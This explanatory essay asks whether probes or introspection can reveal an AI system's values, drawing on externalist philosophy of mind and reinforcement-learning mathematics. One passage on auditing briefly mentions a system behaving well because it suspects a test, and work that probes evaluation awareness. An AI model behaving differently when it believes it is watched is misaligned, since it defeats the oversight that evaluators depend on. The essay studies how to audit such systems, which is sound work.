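# Can an AI system's values be read from its internal states?

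## The question and the argument, step by step

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their rules by hand, so nobody can find out what a system is trying to achieve by reading its program. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with giving AI systems goals that people would endorse, therefore look for the goals inside the trained system. They can ask the system about itself, or measure its internal activity and infer its goals from the measurements. Both methods assume that the goals are inside the system. Externalism, a long-standing position in the philosophy of mind, casts doubt on that assumption because it holds that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside whoever has the state.

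A thermostat illustrates the difficulty. In a 2021 LessWrong discussion of June Ku's post *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, which presents a method for computing people's values from a causal model of the world and the brains in it, a commenter described a simple thermostat in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Suppose the switch closes when the air drops below 20 degrees. If the switch runs a heater, the device keeps the room from getting cold, but if it runs an air conditioner, the same mechanism makes a cold room colder. We need to know what the switch runs to tell what the device aims at, or whether two such thermostats are working together or against each other.

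The commenter thought the same was true of people. If a newly built superintelligence first met a human with an electrode feeding the brain pleasure, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it had first met humans in their ancestral surroundings, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains are much the same in both cases. Ku disagreed, arguing that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a mind that refers to outside things does so through its reasoning, which is internal. On that view, the two thermostats share a *narrow* content, which is fixed by the inside alone, while *wide* content varies with the surroundings.

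Extending the commenter's point about thermostats to any system with goals gives an argument in five steps. In this argument, a system's internal state is everything inside it at a given moment, and its environment is the world that supplies its inputs and receives its outputs, including the system's history and users. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property from a network's internal activity. Introspection is when a system reports its own internal states through a process that depends on those states.

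1. To value something is to have an internal state directed at it.
2. What a state is directed at depends partly on the environment.
3. So identical internal states can carry different values.
4. Probes and introspection reach only internal states.
5. So neither can settle by itself what a system values.

### Steps 1 to 3: from internal states to values

Step 1 is a form of representationalism, the view that believing or wanting something consists in having an inner representation of it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's judgement that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably hold some such view about belief. It also discusses two rival views, neither of which requires any particular internal structure. Dispositionalists identify beliefs and desires with tendencies to act and react in certain ways, and interpretationists with whatever attributions make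 the best sense of a system's behaviour. Someone who holds either view can reject step 1, but this does little to help an auditor with a probe, because a goal might then not correspond to any single internal state the probe could find.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) clarifies what "directed at" involves. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he treats goals as attitudes towards propositions, that is, towards ways the world might be. An auditor who finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* both active in a system cannot tell from this whether it represents killing humans or not killing them. Knowing the full proposition is not enough either, because a system might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. The auditor has to establish both that the state works as a goal and what the goal is about, which is its value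 content. The five steps concern the content. Chalmers grants even a thermostat a goal in a thin sense, such as the temperature being 70 degrees, and the commenter asks what makes that the right description of a bent strip of metal.

The argument depends most on step 2. Chalmers reports that the most popular theories of mental content make content depend on the environment. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes one family of these theories, which ties a state's content to its function and so to the history that gave it that function. The matter is less settled for artificial networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists as an open question whether a vector's content depends on its relation to inputs from the environment or to the behaviour it produces. A reader who thinks only narrow content matters will not accept the argument beyond this step.

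If steps 1 and 2 are correct, step 3 needs little further argument. If content can vary while internal states stay fixed, two systems can be internally identical and still have different values. How often this happens is a separate question, and many changes in a system's surroundings would not change its values.

*Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a more elaborate case, which it credits to a researcher named Sahil. A person lies in bed adjusting the blankets and the window to stay comfortable. An alien superintelligence scans the person and the surroundings and runs a perfect simulation of them on a computer that will fail if it overheats. The simulated person keeps adjusting simulated blankets. They now care about the simulated temperature but not about the temperature of the computer, on which their existence depends.

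One reader of the essay objected that simulated temperature does for a simulated body everything that real temperature does for a real one, so the drive to survive is intact. The essay's author replied instead that one could just tell the simulated person about their situation. Both are reasonable answers to Sahil, who expects AI systems to have trouble acting in their own defence, but neither refutes step 3. The reader accepts that the simulated person's concern is with simulated temperature, and telling the person changes their internal state, so they no longer match the original. The case does need "internal state" to mean computational organisation, since a brain and a computer chip are made of different materials.

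### Why auditors look inside, and what they find there

Auditors rely heavily on behaviour as evidence about a system's goals. But in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues that behavioural tests can't cover the most important case, because developers can't give a system a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm to check that it would refuse. They have to extrapolate from safe situations to dangerous ones, which is less reliable if the system is working against them and behaves well because it suspects a test, or if its work is too complicated for people to judge. Models do carry some internal trace of the difference between tests and real use, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) tried to capture it with a probe. An auditor who could read the goal itself would know whether good behaviour came from good aims or from caution. Carlsmith still rates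 behavioural testing highly, because developers can test a model in far more situations than anyone could arrange for a person, and would combine it with work on the internals.

The internals of a language model are numbers. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that transform them. The *weights* are the numbers that determine the transformations. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The *activations* are the vectors that the layers produce for a particular text, the model's current context, so they change when the text changes. In OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published its weights from every stage of training, each token has a vector of 5,120 numbers that passes through 64 layers.

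Chalmers relates this to an old distinction between standing and active attitudes. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though the belief is inactive. Similarly, a network would store standing attitudes in its weights, and the attitudes active at a given moment would show up in its activations. A goal could therefore be stored in the weights without showing up in the activations on a given text.

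**Linear probes.** Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, built a probe for what a model favours. They offered two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model chose to do. From many such choices they calculated a utility score μ for each task, so that tasks the model tended to pick scored higher. They then took the activation vector x at the end of each task's prompt and fitted the formula

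μ̂ = wᵀx + b

where μ̂ is the predicted score, b is a constant, and w is a list of coefficients, one for each number in x. To compute wᵀx, one multiplies each number in x by its coefficient and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction x lies. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the predictions come close to the measured scores, with a penalty on large coefficients to stop the probe from memorising accidents of the data. The language model itself does not change. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks for the fitting, 1,000 to choose the size of the penalty, and another 1,000 to test the probe on tasks it had not been fitted to.

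For a yes-or-no property the recipe is nearly the same. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) passes the sum through a function σ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, which gives a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is again the activation vector. With N labelled sentences, training then minimises

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label yᵢ for a sentence sᵢ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A cruder method, used in the study of evaluation awareness, needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation for one kind of text from the average for the other kind and uses the difference as the direction.

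A probe that does well on new examples shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them, and trained a probe to tell which. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. On an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe could therefore pick up the signal even though the network had not learned to use it.

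**Steering.** To test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model runs and watch for a change. Gilg and colleagues added their vector to the tokens of one task, subtracted it from the tokens of the other, and checked whether the model's choice changed. Chalmers describes an earlier experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found probes that could read the board state from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is much stronger evidence that the activations represent the tile than a probe's accuracy alone would be.

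Goals are harder to probe than game boards because training a probe takes examples with known answers, and a model's goals are what is in dispute. For this reason, Chalmers doubts that probing extends easily from belief-like states to goals. Gilg and colleagues address this problem by deriving the answers from the model's choices. They looked for an *evaluative representation*, a state that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, rather than a descriptive property. Their example of the difference is representing an ice cream as good rather than as cold.

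The formula also makes step 4 exact for probes. A trained probe's only input is x, so two systems with the same x get the same score even if their environments differ. The environment mattered earlier, when researchers collected choices in a particular setting to use as labels, but the formula includes no check that this setting still holds. The same is true of introspection, because a model computes its report from its weights and activations. Internal duplicates therefore give the same report, apart from any randomness in word choice. Step 4 does allow that internal states may contain traces of the environment, since training shapes the weights and the context shapes the activations. A probe can read those traces, but it can't detect facts that have left none.

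**Personas.** Language models pose a further complication of their own, because they can adopt different personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across a single speaker's documents. According to a widely discussed hypothesis, a model that learns to predict text from millions of speakers learns to simulate such characters, and later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. A prompt can bring out others. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) cites work linking the expression of a persona to directions in the activations, and Gilg and colleagues compared the default Assistant with other personas, including an "evil" one with very different preferences. The question of what a model values may therefore have a separate answer for each character it plays. This is not yet a case of step 3, because a new prompt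 changes the activations, so the internal states no longer match. Only the weights stay the same, which is a reason to doubt that values can be read from the weights alone.

### Self-transparency and its two halves

*Self-transparency* is the assumption that an agent's internal states settle its values and reveal them, both to the agent (the first-person claim) and to an observer with full access to those states (the third-person claim). Step 5 bears on both claims, but an observer who also knows the environment could still be able to tell what the agent values. Chalmers, who takes externalism seriously, proposes giving the interpreter relevant facts about the agent's surroundings as well as the computational facts.

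An observer can identify things about a system that the system itself cannot report. An engineer who knows a thermostat's wiring, for example, can tell what it regulates. Rubin and colleagues found a similar gap in a language model. Early in OLMo's training, after 8.4 billion tokens of text, their probe identified the sentence whose activations they had altered 98.3 percent of the time, while the model did no better than chance when asked which sentence it was. By the end of the base model's training, the probe reached 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent. The size of the gap depended heavily on the set-up. When the researchers altered the activations at a later layer, the finished model's score fell to 37.7 percent. The location of an alteration is also much simpler than a value, but the experiment shows that information can be easy to read from a system that cannot yet report it.

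The reverse is also possible, though hypothetical. Carlsmith raises the prospect of superhuman systems that think in concepts humans cannot understand. Such a system might know what it was pursuing, while an auditor with a record of every weight and activation might still be unable to say what that was. A defender of the third-person claim can answer that a cleverer observer would be able to. That answer preserves the claim in principle, but it doesn't help the people who have to decide whether to deploy the system.

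## How the content of a goal can depend on the world outside the agent

Step 2 of the argument is that what an internal state is directed at depends partly on the environment. Two thought experiments from the 1970s, one about water and one about arthritis, persuaded many philosophers of this. Both concern the meanings of words and the contents of beliefs, so applying them to goals requires further argument.

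### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for the liquid its inhabitants call "water". This liquid tastes like water, quenches thirst and fills the lakes and seas, but it has a different, long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The story is set in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell XYZ from H₂O. Oscar lives on Earth, and his twin lives on Twin Earth. Ignoring the water in their bodies, the two are exact duplicates, with the same feelings and the same thoughts running through their heads. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applied to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ.

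His reason was that people who point at a glass and call its contents "water" mean that liquid and anything else that is the same liquid. Scientists have to find out what counts as the same liquid, which may take centuries. If someone had shown Oscar a sample of XYZ in 1750, he would have called it water, but he would have been wrong.

What a word refers to can depend on other people as well as on chemistry. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred only to elms, because he shared a language with other people.

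In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) applied this social dependence to thoughts. A man has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary opinions about it. He comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh, but his doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and sensations and hearing the same words, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments like the one in his thigh. According to Burge, the man in this community has no thoughts about arthritis, since he has no word for it and no obvious way to have acquired the idea. He fears a broader condition with the same name.

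The man's fear and his judgement that one illness is better than another are both close to values. If Burge is right, the content of both changes when the people around him use a word differently. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* says that Burge's conclusion covers desires as well as beliefs.

*Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, corrects Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" by saying that the content is in the head, but external reality partly determines which content it is. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared this to sunburn. A sunburn is entirely on the skin, but it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it, and a lamp could leave skin in exactly the same condition. Similarly, a goal could be inside an AI system even though examining the system would not reveal what the goal was about.

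### What do the two Oscars want?

Suppose Oscar and his twin are both thirsty and both say "I want some water". If desires work like beliefs, Oscar wants H₂O and his twin wants XYZ.

Woodling (2016), in *Externalist Thought Experiments and Directions of Fit*, tested this with a traveller who unknowingly moves to Twin Earth with a bottle of water from Earth. Many externalists think that after enough time there, the traveller's concept of water would come to refer to XYZ. One day the traveller wants a drink of water and drinks from the old bottle. If the desire is now for XYZ, the drink has not satisfied it, and the traveller still needs a glass of something that seems exactly the same. Woodling finds this implausible. The arthritis case has a similarly odd result. When the patient says "I want the arthritis in my thigh to go away", the externalist has to say he has a desire that nothing could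 satisfy, since arthritis cannot occur in a thigh, even though he would surely be content if the pain stopped.

An externalist could reply that the environment affects the content of beliefs but not of desires. Woodling answers that beliefs and desires would then no longer match. Someone who wanted water and believed that XYZ came out of the kitchen tap would have no reason to go to the kitchen. Another reply is that the traveller has two desires, and that the bottle satisfies the desire to quench a thirst but not the desire for water. But after hearing the whole story, the traveller would probably not conclude that the drink had been the wrong one.

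Woodling claims only that the classic cases cannot establish externalism on their own, and this seems right. The bottle case works because thirsty people don't care about chemistry, but other desires are for a particular person or thing. Someone who longs to see their sister does not get what they want if a perfect lookalike turns up, even if they never find out, and their own duplicate on a distant planet would be longing to see a different woman. Putnam makes the related point that, in the ordinary sense of the word, you can be jealous of someone only if that person exists, so jealousy involves more than the state of one mind. Step 2 is therefore plausible for some desires and not for others, depending on what the person cares about.

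The content of a goal may also depend on why someone is interpreting it. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) wrote that he would translate the twin's "water" simply as "water", and that whether he treated it as differing in meaning depended on his reasons for interpreting it. For example, a chemical supplier filling an order for "water" would need to know which of the two Oscars placed it, but a waiter would not.

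### One model in two places

Externalists disagree about which outside facts matter, and this affects AI systems because developers can copy them exactly. Suppose a company trains a language model to manage grain stocks at an English mill where "corn" means wheat. When the figure for corn falls below 50 tonnes, an internal state becomes active and the model orders more. An American brewery then buys a copy. The manager wants the model to keep barley in stock, but the stock sheet has no entry for barley, so the manager uses the entry for "corn", which means maize in the United States. The installer mistakenly connects that entry to a bin of rye, so the figure tracks the amount of rye. When the model places an order, the supplier delivers more of whatever is in the bin, which is rye.

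One morning both copies receive the same stock sheet, showing 40 tonnes of corn. Their weights and activations match exactly, so any probe would give the same reading for both. What each copy is trying to keep in stock depends on the theory of content:

| Outside fact that settles the content | Copy at the mill | Copy at the brewery |
|---|---|---|
| Present causes and effects | Wheat | Rye |
| Training history | Wheat | Wheat |
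| Local linguistic community | Wheat | Maize |
| Intentions of the people using it | Wheat | Barley |

According to causal theories, a state represents whatever it has the right causal connection with. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a desire to eat ice cream, which represents ice cream because it tends to cause a person to eat some. They think a language model that learns from text can still meet this kind of condition, because cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's activations.

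The brewery example shows a weakness in the simplest causal theories. If the copy's goal is about whatever its internal state now responds to and brings about, the installer has given it a new goal of keeping rye in stock, and it is achieving that goal, but the manager would say it is failing. Causal theorists have added conditions to allow for mistakes of this kind. In Jerry Fodor's version, a painted mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it, so the concept is still about zebras.

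**Training history.** Teleosemantic theories allow for mistakes by linking a state's content to its function. In versions developed by Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others, that function depends on why evolution or learning preserved the state. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured toads with this state because they caught more flies. Karen Neander concludes that the state represents small, dark, moving objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can take the place of natural selection because it retains weights that reduce the model's errors. They think both processes supply a standard for when a state is working normally, even though mutations are random and changes to weights are not.

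On this theory, copying a model cannot change its goals, because the copies share a history. Both copies in the example aim at wheat, and the one at the brewery makes a mistake whenever it orders anything else. Two identical networks could have different goals only if different training had produced the same weights, which is very unlikely to happen by accident in networks with billions of weights. History-based theories therefore support step 2 in principle, but if they are right, an auditor has less to worry about in practice. If the auditor knows what training selected for, a correct reading of one copy is correct for all of them.

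The hard case for these theories is Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being assembled by a bolt of lightning. Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on a strict historical theory his thoughts have no content, and he would pour himself a drink without wanting one. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund says that this is arguably an unwanted consequence, and takes the case to show that a theory relying heavily on evolution cannot be a general theory of meaning. A milder version could arise with AI systems if an engineer wrote numbers directly into a network's weights and created a working component that no training process had selected. It would be strange if that component represented nothing while an identical one produced by training represented wheat.

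**The linguistic community.** Burge's case suggests that the brewery's copy aims at maize, because that is what the people around it call corn. David Chalmers calls this mechanism *deference* in *Twenty-First Excursus*. A speaker uses a word deferentially when its reference depends on how others in the community use it. Deference can affect almost any word, even "zero". Language models seem especially likely to be deferential, since they learn their words from other people's writing, and Chalmers suggests elsewhere that they arguably inherit the meanings of those words. But it isn't obvious which people a model defers to. If it defers to the people who wrote its training text, this theory becomes a theory about history, and both copies aim at the same thing. If it defers to its current users, the content of its goal changes when the model is shipped abroad.

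**Designers and users.** *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that because AI systems are artefacts, their functions should not be identified from their training history. It defines a system's *deployment function* as whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word.

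The paper argues that parts of a neural network can have functions even though engineers don't know what most of them do and so cannot have intended them to do anything. Its example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but the minerals still had the function of forming those structures, because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Similarly, a network component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's purpose, and the component misrepresents when its function is to carry some piece of information and it fails to do so. The paper grants that theories based on training history can also account for malfunction and misrepresentation, but it argues for deployment functions on the grounds that interpretability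 researchers usually want to know how well a system performs the tasks people use it for now.

Taking a goal's content from the users' intentions works well for the stock model. If the manager asks a technician why the model is failing to keep barley in stock, the technician should look for the fault with barley in mind. The theory works less well for finding out what a system values, because an auditor wants to know whether the system is pursuing something its users did not intend, and any such goal would count as a malfunction under the theory. The theory also implies that a goal's content could change as soon as a new owner decided to use the system for something else, before the system had received any new input.

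### The charge against interpretability research

Philosophers have also used externalism to criticise how people study AI systems. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that the contents of these systems need an externalist explanation. Their main example is Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question. The bank comes closer to an answer when it explains that programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases until its scores matched those of human assessors. Cappelen and Dever start from this causal history in their own account of what SmartCredit's outputs mean.

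If they are right, researchers are wrong to assume that a network's internal workings settle what its states mean. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) complain that people have thought about what AI systems represent with almost no reference to thirty years of work in the philosophy of language. They say that even when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes a controversial argument to show that this is what the output means.

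SmartCredit is not yet an example of step 3, because different training data would have given it different weights. To make it one, suppose that a farming company's soil records, once converted into numbers, happened to match the bank's files exactly, and that its soil grades matched the credit scores. The same training procedure would then produce the same network. An output of 550 would describe a borrower at the bank and a field at the farming company, and Lucie could not tell which from the network alone.

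The charge of internalism is only partly fair, however, because researchers usually rely on the environment when they label a unit in a network. They find out what makes the unit active, which, as Chalmers points out, means asking which features of the world typically cause it to fire. This also relies on something like an informational theory of content. The greater danger is that they label a unit in one environment and keep using that label in another.

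Cappelen and Dever also think that externalism may be only contingently true of human language, so AI systems could get their contents in a quite different way. Eklund replies that some form of externalism could still be necessarily true, because a creature might need the right relations with its surroundings to have any thoughts.

### Goals that point outward by design

A developer may deliberately give an AI system a goal that refers to the outside world, such as doing what its operator wants, whoever the operator turns out to be. Suppose two firms run copies of a model with this goal, and both operators type "clear out the old files". One means last year's drafts, and the other means everything from before a merger. The copies have received the same input, so their internal states match. Both delete last year's drafts, so only the first copy has done what its operator wanted.

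The copies share a standing goal, to do what the operator wants, and a plan, to delete the drafts. An auditor might find both by looking inside the system. But different outcomes would fulfil the goal for each copy, because this depends on the wishes of a person outside the system. A probe can't detect this difference while the copies' internal states are the same. If the disappointed operator complains, the copies' contexts and activations will differ, and a probe might then detect the difference.

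The same distinction applies if somebody steals the model. A model whose goal is to serve whoever operates it would now work for the thief, although its goal had not changed. A model whose goal is to serve one particular firm would have a reason to refuse once it learned of the theft. These goals have different internal bases, so an auditor could in principle tell them apart by examining the models' internal states, even if the models had behaved identically while the firm operated them.

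Whether the two copies have the same values depends partly on what we call a value. They do if a value is a standing goal, but not if it is a concrete outcome. The people affected by the system will mostly care about the outcomes.

### Does "good" work like "water"?

People often express the values that matter most to them with words such as "good" and "right". If these words worked like "water", two systems could both pursue what they call "good", aim at different things, and both be correct in their own language.

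In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to argue against a form of moral realism. On this view, moral words such as "good" and "right" refer to whichever properties regulate people's use of them, much as H₂O regulates the use of "water". Suppose that on Earth these are properties described by consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and on Moral Twin Earth they are properties described by a theory of duties that hold regardless of results. People on both planets use the words to evaluate actions and decide what to do. An Earthling says that breaking a certain promise would be right, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it would be wrong. If "right" worked like "water", they would be talking about different properties. Horgan and Timmons thought it much more natural to say that the two speakers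 disagree.

Their example suggests that the meaning of "good" depends more on its role in guiding choices than on what causes people to apply it. Chalmers also thinks that Putnam's argument does not apply to the core uses of "friend", "action" and "cause". If it doesn't apply to "good" either, a state that represents something as good could keep that meaning when a system moves to a new environment, which would be encouraging for anyone looking for evaluative representations.

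But Moral Twin Earth is weaker evidence about step 3 than Twin Earth is. The inhabitants of the two planets have different moral outlooks and would make different choices, so they are not internal duplicates. A realist can also say that they seem to disagree only because their plans conflict, whatever their words refer to. And even if "good" has the same meaning everywhere, two systems can disagree about what is good and so pursue opposite outcomes.

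### Narrow content and the internalist reply

Internalists accept that something differs between Oscar and his twin, but they think the two share an important kind of content, called narrow content. The content of a system's internal state is *narrow* if every possible duplicate of the system has a corresponding state with the same content, and *wide* if some possible duplicate has a corresponding state with different content.

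The definition of narrow content depends on what counts as a duplicate. Chalmers discusses Justin Fisher's example of pulselings, creatures whose brains need a pulse of cosmic rays every hundredth of a second to work normally. A pulseling's brain could be physically identical for a moment to the brain of a creature that evolved without the pulses, even if the pulseling was driving and the other creature was playing a saxophone. If a momentary physical match were enough, no content would be narrow, not even the content of "and". Chalmers therefore requires duplicates to share their local dispositions, so that each would go from one internal state to the next in the same way. Similarly, duplicate neural networks must run the same calculation, because two programs could use the same weights and activations in different calculations.

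In Chalmers's *two-dimensional* account, narrow content is a function. Its input is a centred world, which is a complete way things could be, with one individual and one time marked as the thinker's own position. Its output is whatever the thinker's state would pick out from that position. If N is the function and c is the position that a system actually occupies, then

wide content = N(c)

Oscar and his twin have the same N for "water", which is roughly "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and rivers around me". N picks out H₂O from Oscar's position and XYZ from his twin's. The account has a second dimension because Oscar can also think about situations that aren't actual. Since the water around him is in fact H₂O, his word still refers to H₂O when he imagines lakes full of something else. The goal of serving one's operator has the same structure. Its N is "whatever my operator wants",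 and c determines who the operator is.

The account also handles a case that is difficult for externalists. *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth* considers a planet whose inhabitants are duplicates of us, but where the rivers, the lakes and the liquid from the taps are an illusion. Externalists have to explain what concept these people express by "water" when there is no liquid for it to be about. On the two-dimensional account, they have the same N as we do, but in their world it picks out nothing. Language models are in a similar position when developers test them in simulated offices with invented customers.

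In *Narrow Content and Representation*, Frank Jackson argues that Twin Earth does not support wide content of belief. He considers what "water" might mean. If it means any watery liquid, or any natural kind that is usually watery, then each Oscar's word refers to both H₂O and XYZ. If it means the only natural kind that is usually watery, it refers to nothing, because there are two such kinds. The Oscars refer to different liquids only if "water" means the watery kind that stands in a certain relation to the speaker. They are then like two people who each believe there is an apple above their own head. Both people take things to be the same way, even though different apples make their beliefs true.

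Jackson means this to apply to desires too. In one of his examples, he hears a man on the phone in the next room and does not know that it is Fred. His belief that a man is talking there is not about Fred in particular. Similarly, if he wanted the man to speak more quietly, his desire would not be about Fred in particular, even though only Fred could satisfy it.

An externalist may object that Oscar's word refers to H₂O because he has been in contact with H₂O, whatever description he has in mind. Jackson replies with a case without any contact. Scientists on both planets notice a gap in their periodic tables and infer an undiscovered element, which they call "elusium". The missing elements are different, and neither has ever affected anyone. Causal contact cannot explain why the two groups refer to different elements, but the fact that each group means an element in its own surroundings can.

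June Ku gave a similar reply to the commenter who raised the thermostat example. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning, so meaning must include more than what a term applies to. Ku calls this extra part an intension, a function from possible worlds to what the term refers to in each, and holds that it does not depend on the external world. On this *neo-descriptivist* view, we should attribute a description such as "the cause of these sensory states" to a system when that explains its workings better than a purely sensory description would, for instance because the system reasons according to the rules of causal models. Ku favours intensions because they explain behaviour through processes inside the brain, whereas explanations in terms of distant objects can look like action at a distance.

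The commenter asked for whom this would be the better explanation. A being that could track every particle in a brain would predict a person's behaviour perfectly without mentioning wants. Ku regards wants as real because physical states count as wants when they play the right role, but the commenter's question is still difficult if several descriptions of that role fit equally well.

If the internalists are right, step 3 is true only of wide content, since identical systems share N but may differ in N(c). Deference is harder for them to account for. They could say that the arthritis patient's narrow content involves "the condition that people around me call arthritis", but he wants relief from his pain and probably isn't thinking about how other people use words. Woodling's suggestion, "pain that feels like arthritis feels", is closer to what he cares about. Chalmers expects that interpreters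 could usually rely on descriptions like "the clear liquid around here" without losing much explanatory power.

They would still have to find the right description. The stock model might aim to maintain its supply of whatever people nearby call corn, or of whatever is in the bin connected to the entry. It might only aim to keep a number on a sheet above 50. Each is a possible N, and each would have led both copies to place the same order on the morning the sheet showed 40 tonnes.

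## How one mechanism can fit several goals

Whether the two copies of the stock model have the same goal depends on a disputed theory of content. We can reach step 3 without one by using the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward, a number it receives after each action. Researchers usually describe the agent's goal with a reward function R, which gives the reward for each action in each situation. Many agents instead store estimates of how much reward an action will bring in the long run. To work out R from these estimates, we need to know how the world responds to the agent's actions.

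### One table in two worlds

A simple agent of this kind has a table of numbers Q(s,a), one for each action a in each state s of the world. Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then always acts as well as it can. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. The agent looks up its current state and takes the action with the highest number.

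Each number has two parts, the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads. Let T(s'|s,a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and let max Q(s',·) be the highest number in the table for s'. Then

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) max Q(s',·)

where the sum covers every possible next state. Moving the last term to the other side gives the reward function for which the table is correct:

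R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) max Q(s',·)

The table Q is inside the agent, but T is a fact about the world.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, two actions, x and y, and γ = 0.5. The agent's table has Q(A,x) = 2, Q(A,y) = 1, Q(B,x) = 4 and Q(B,y) = 0, so it chooses x in both states. In state A of World 1, x keeps the agent in A and y takes it to B. In World 2, these effects are swapped. In both worlds, either action keeps the agent in B once it is there.

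In World 1, the reward for x in A is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the reward for y is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. In World 2, the reward for x is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, and the reward for y is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

| State and action | Q | Reward in World 1 | Reward in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, x | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, y | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B, x | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B, y | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In World 1, the agent values x for its own sake. It stays in A permanently, collecting a reward of 1 at every step, because the penalty for moving to B outweighs the higher rewards there. In World 2, no action in A brings any reward, and the agent chooses x only to get to B. The table and the choices are the same in both worlds.

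Suppose the agent comes from World 1, but an auditor mistakenly uses the T of World 2 and concludes that the agent has no preference between actions in A. If the auditor then builds a better agent for World 1 with the rewards inferred this way, the new agent will leave A immediately by choosing y, which the original reward function penalises.

To know what an agent would still want once a means stopped working, people need to distinguish what it wants for itself from what it wants as a means. That distinction is lost if an agent's values are defined as whatever its table ranks highly. One could argue for this definition on the grounds that the agent never consults R. The two agents would then have the same values, and the table would reveal them.

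The two agents are exact duplicates only until they act. After both choose x in A, one is in A and the other is in B, so their current states differ even though their tables still match. They share a table only because two different training processes happened to produce the same one. The auditor's problem doesn't depend on this coincidence, because it also arises with a single agent if the auditor has the table but doesn't know which world it is for.

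### What remains open when the world is known

Knowing T is enough to recover R in this example because the reward depends only on the state and the action. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) also consider rewards that depend on the state the action leads to. Then the Q-values and T together fix only each action's average reward over the states it might lead to.

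Suppose an action leads to state C or state D with equal probability, and its average reward is 5. The reward might be 5 in either case, or 10 for reaching C and nothing for reaching D, or the reverse. These differences don't matter while the odds stay the same. But if the agent moves to a world where the action always leads to C, its reward could be 5, 10, 0 or any other number L, because a reward of L for C and 10 − L for D also averages 5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's consequences change, a reward function that fits all the old Q-values can give the action any average reward in the new world. They point out that the result relies on letting rewards depend on the next state.

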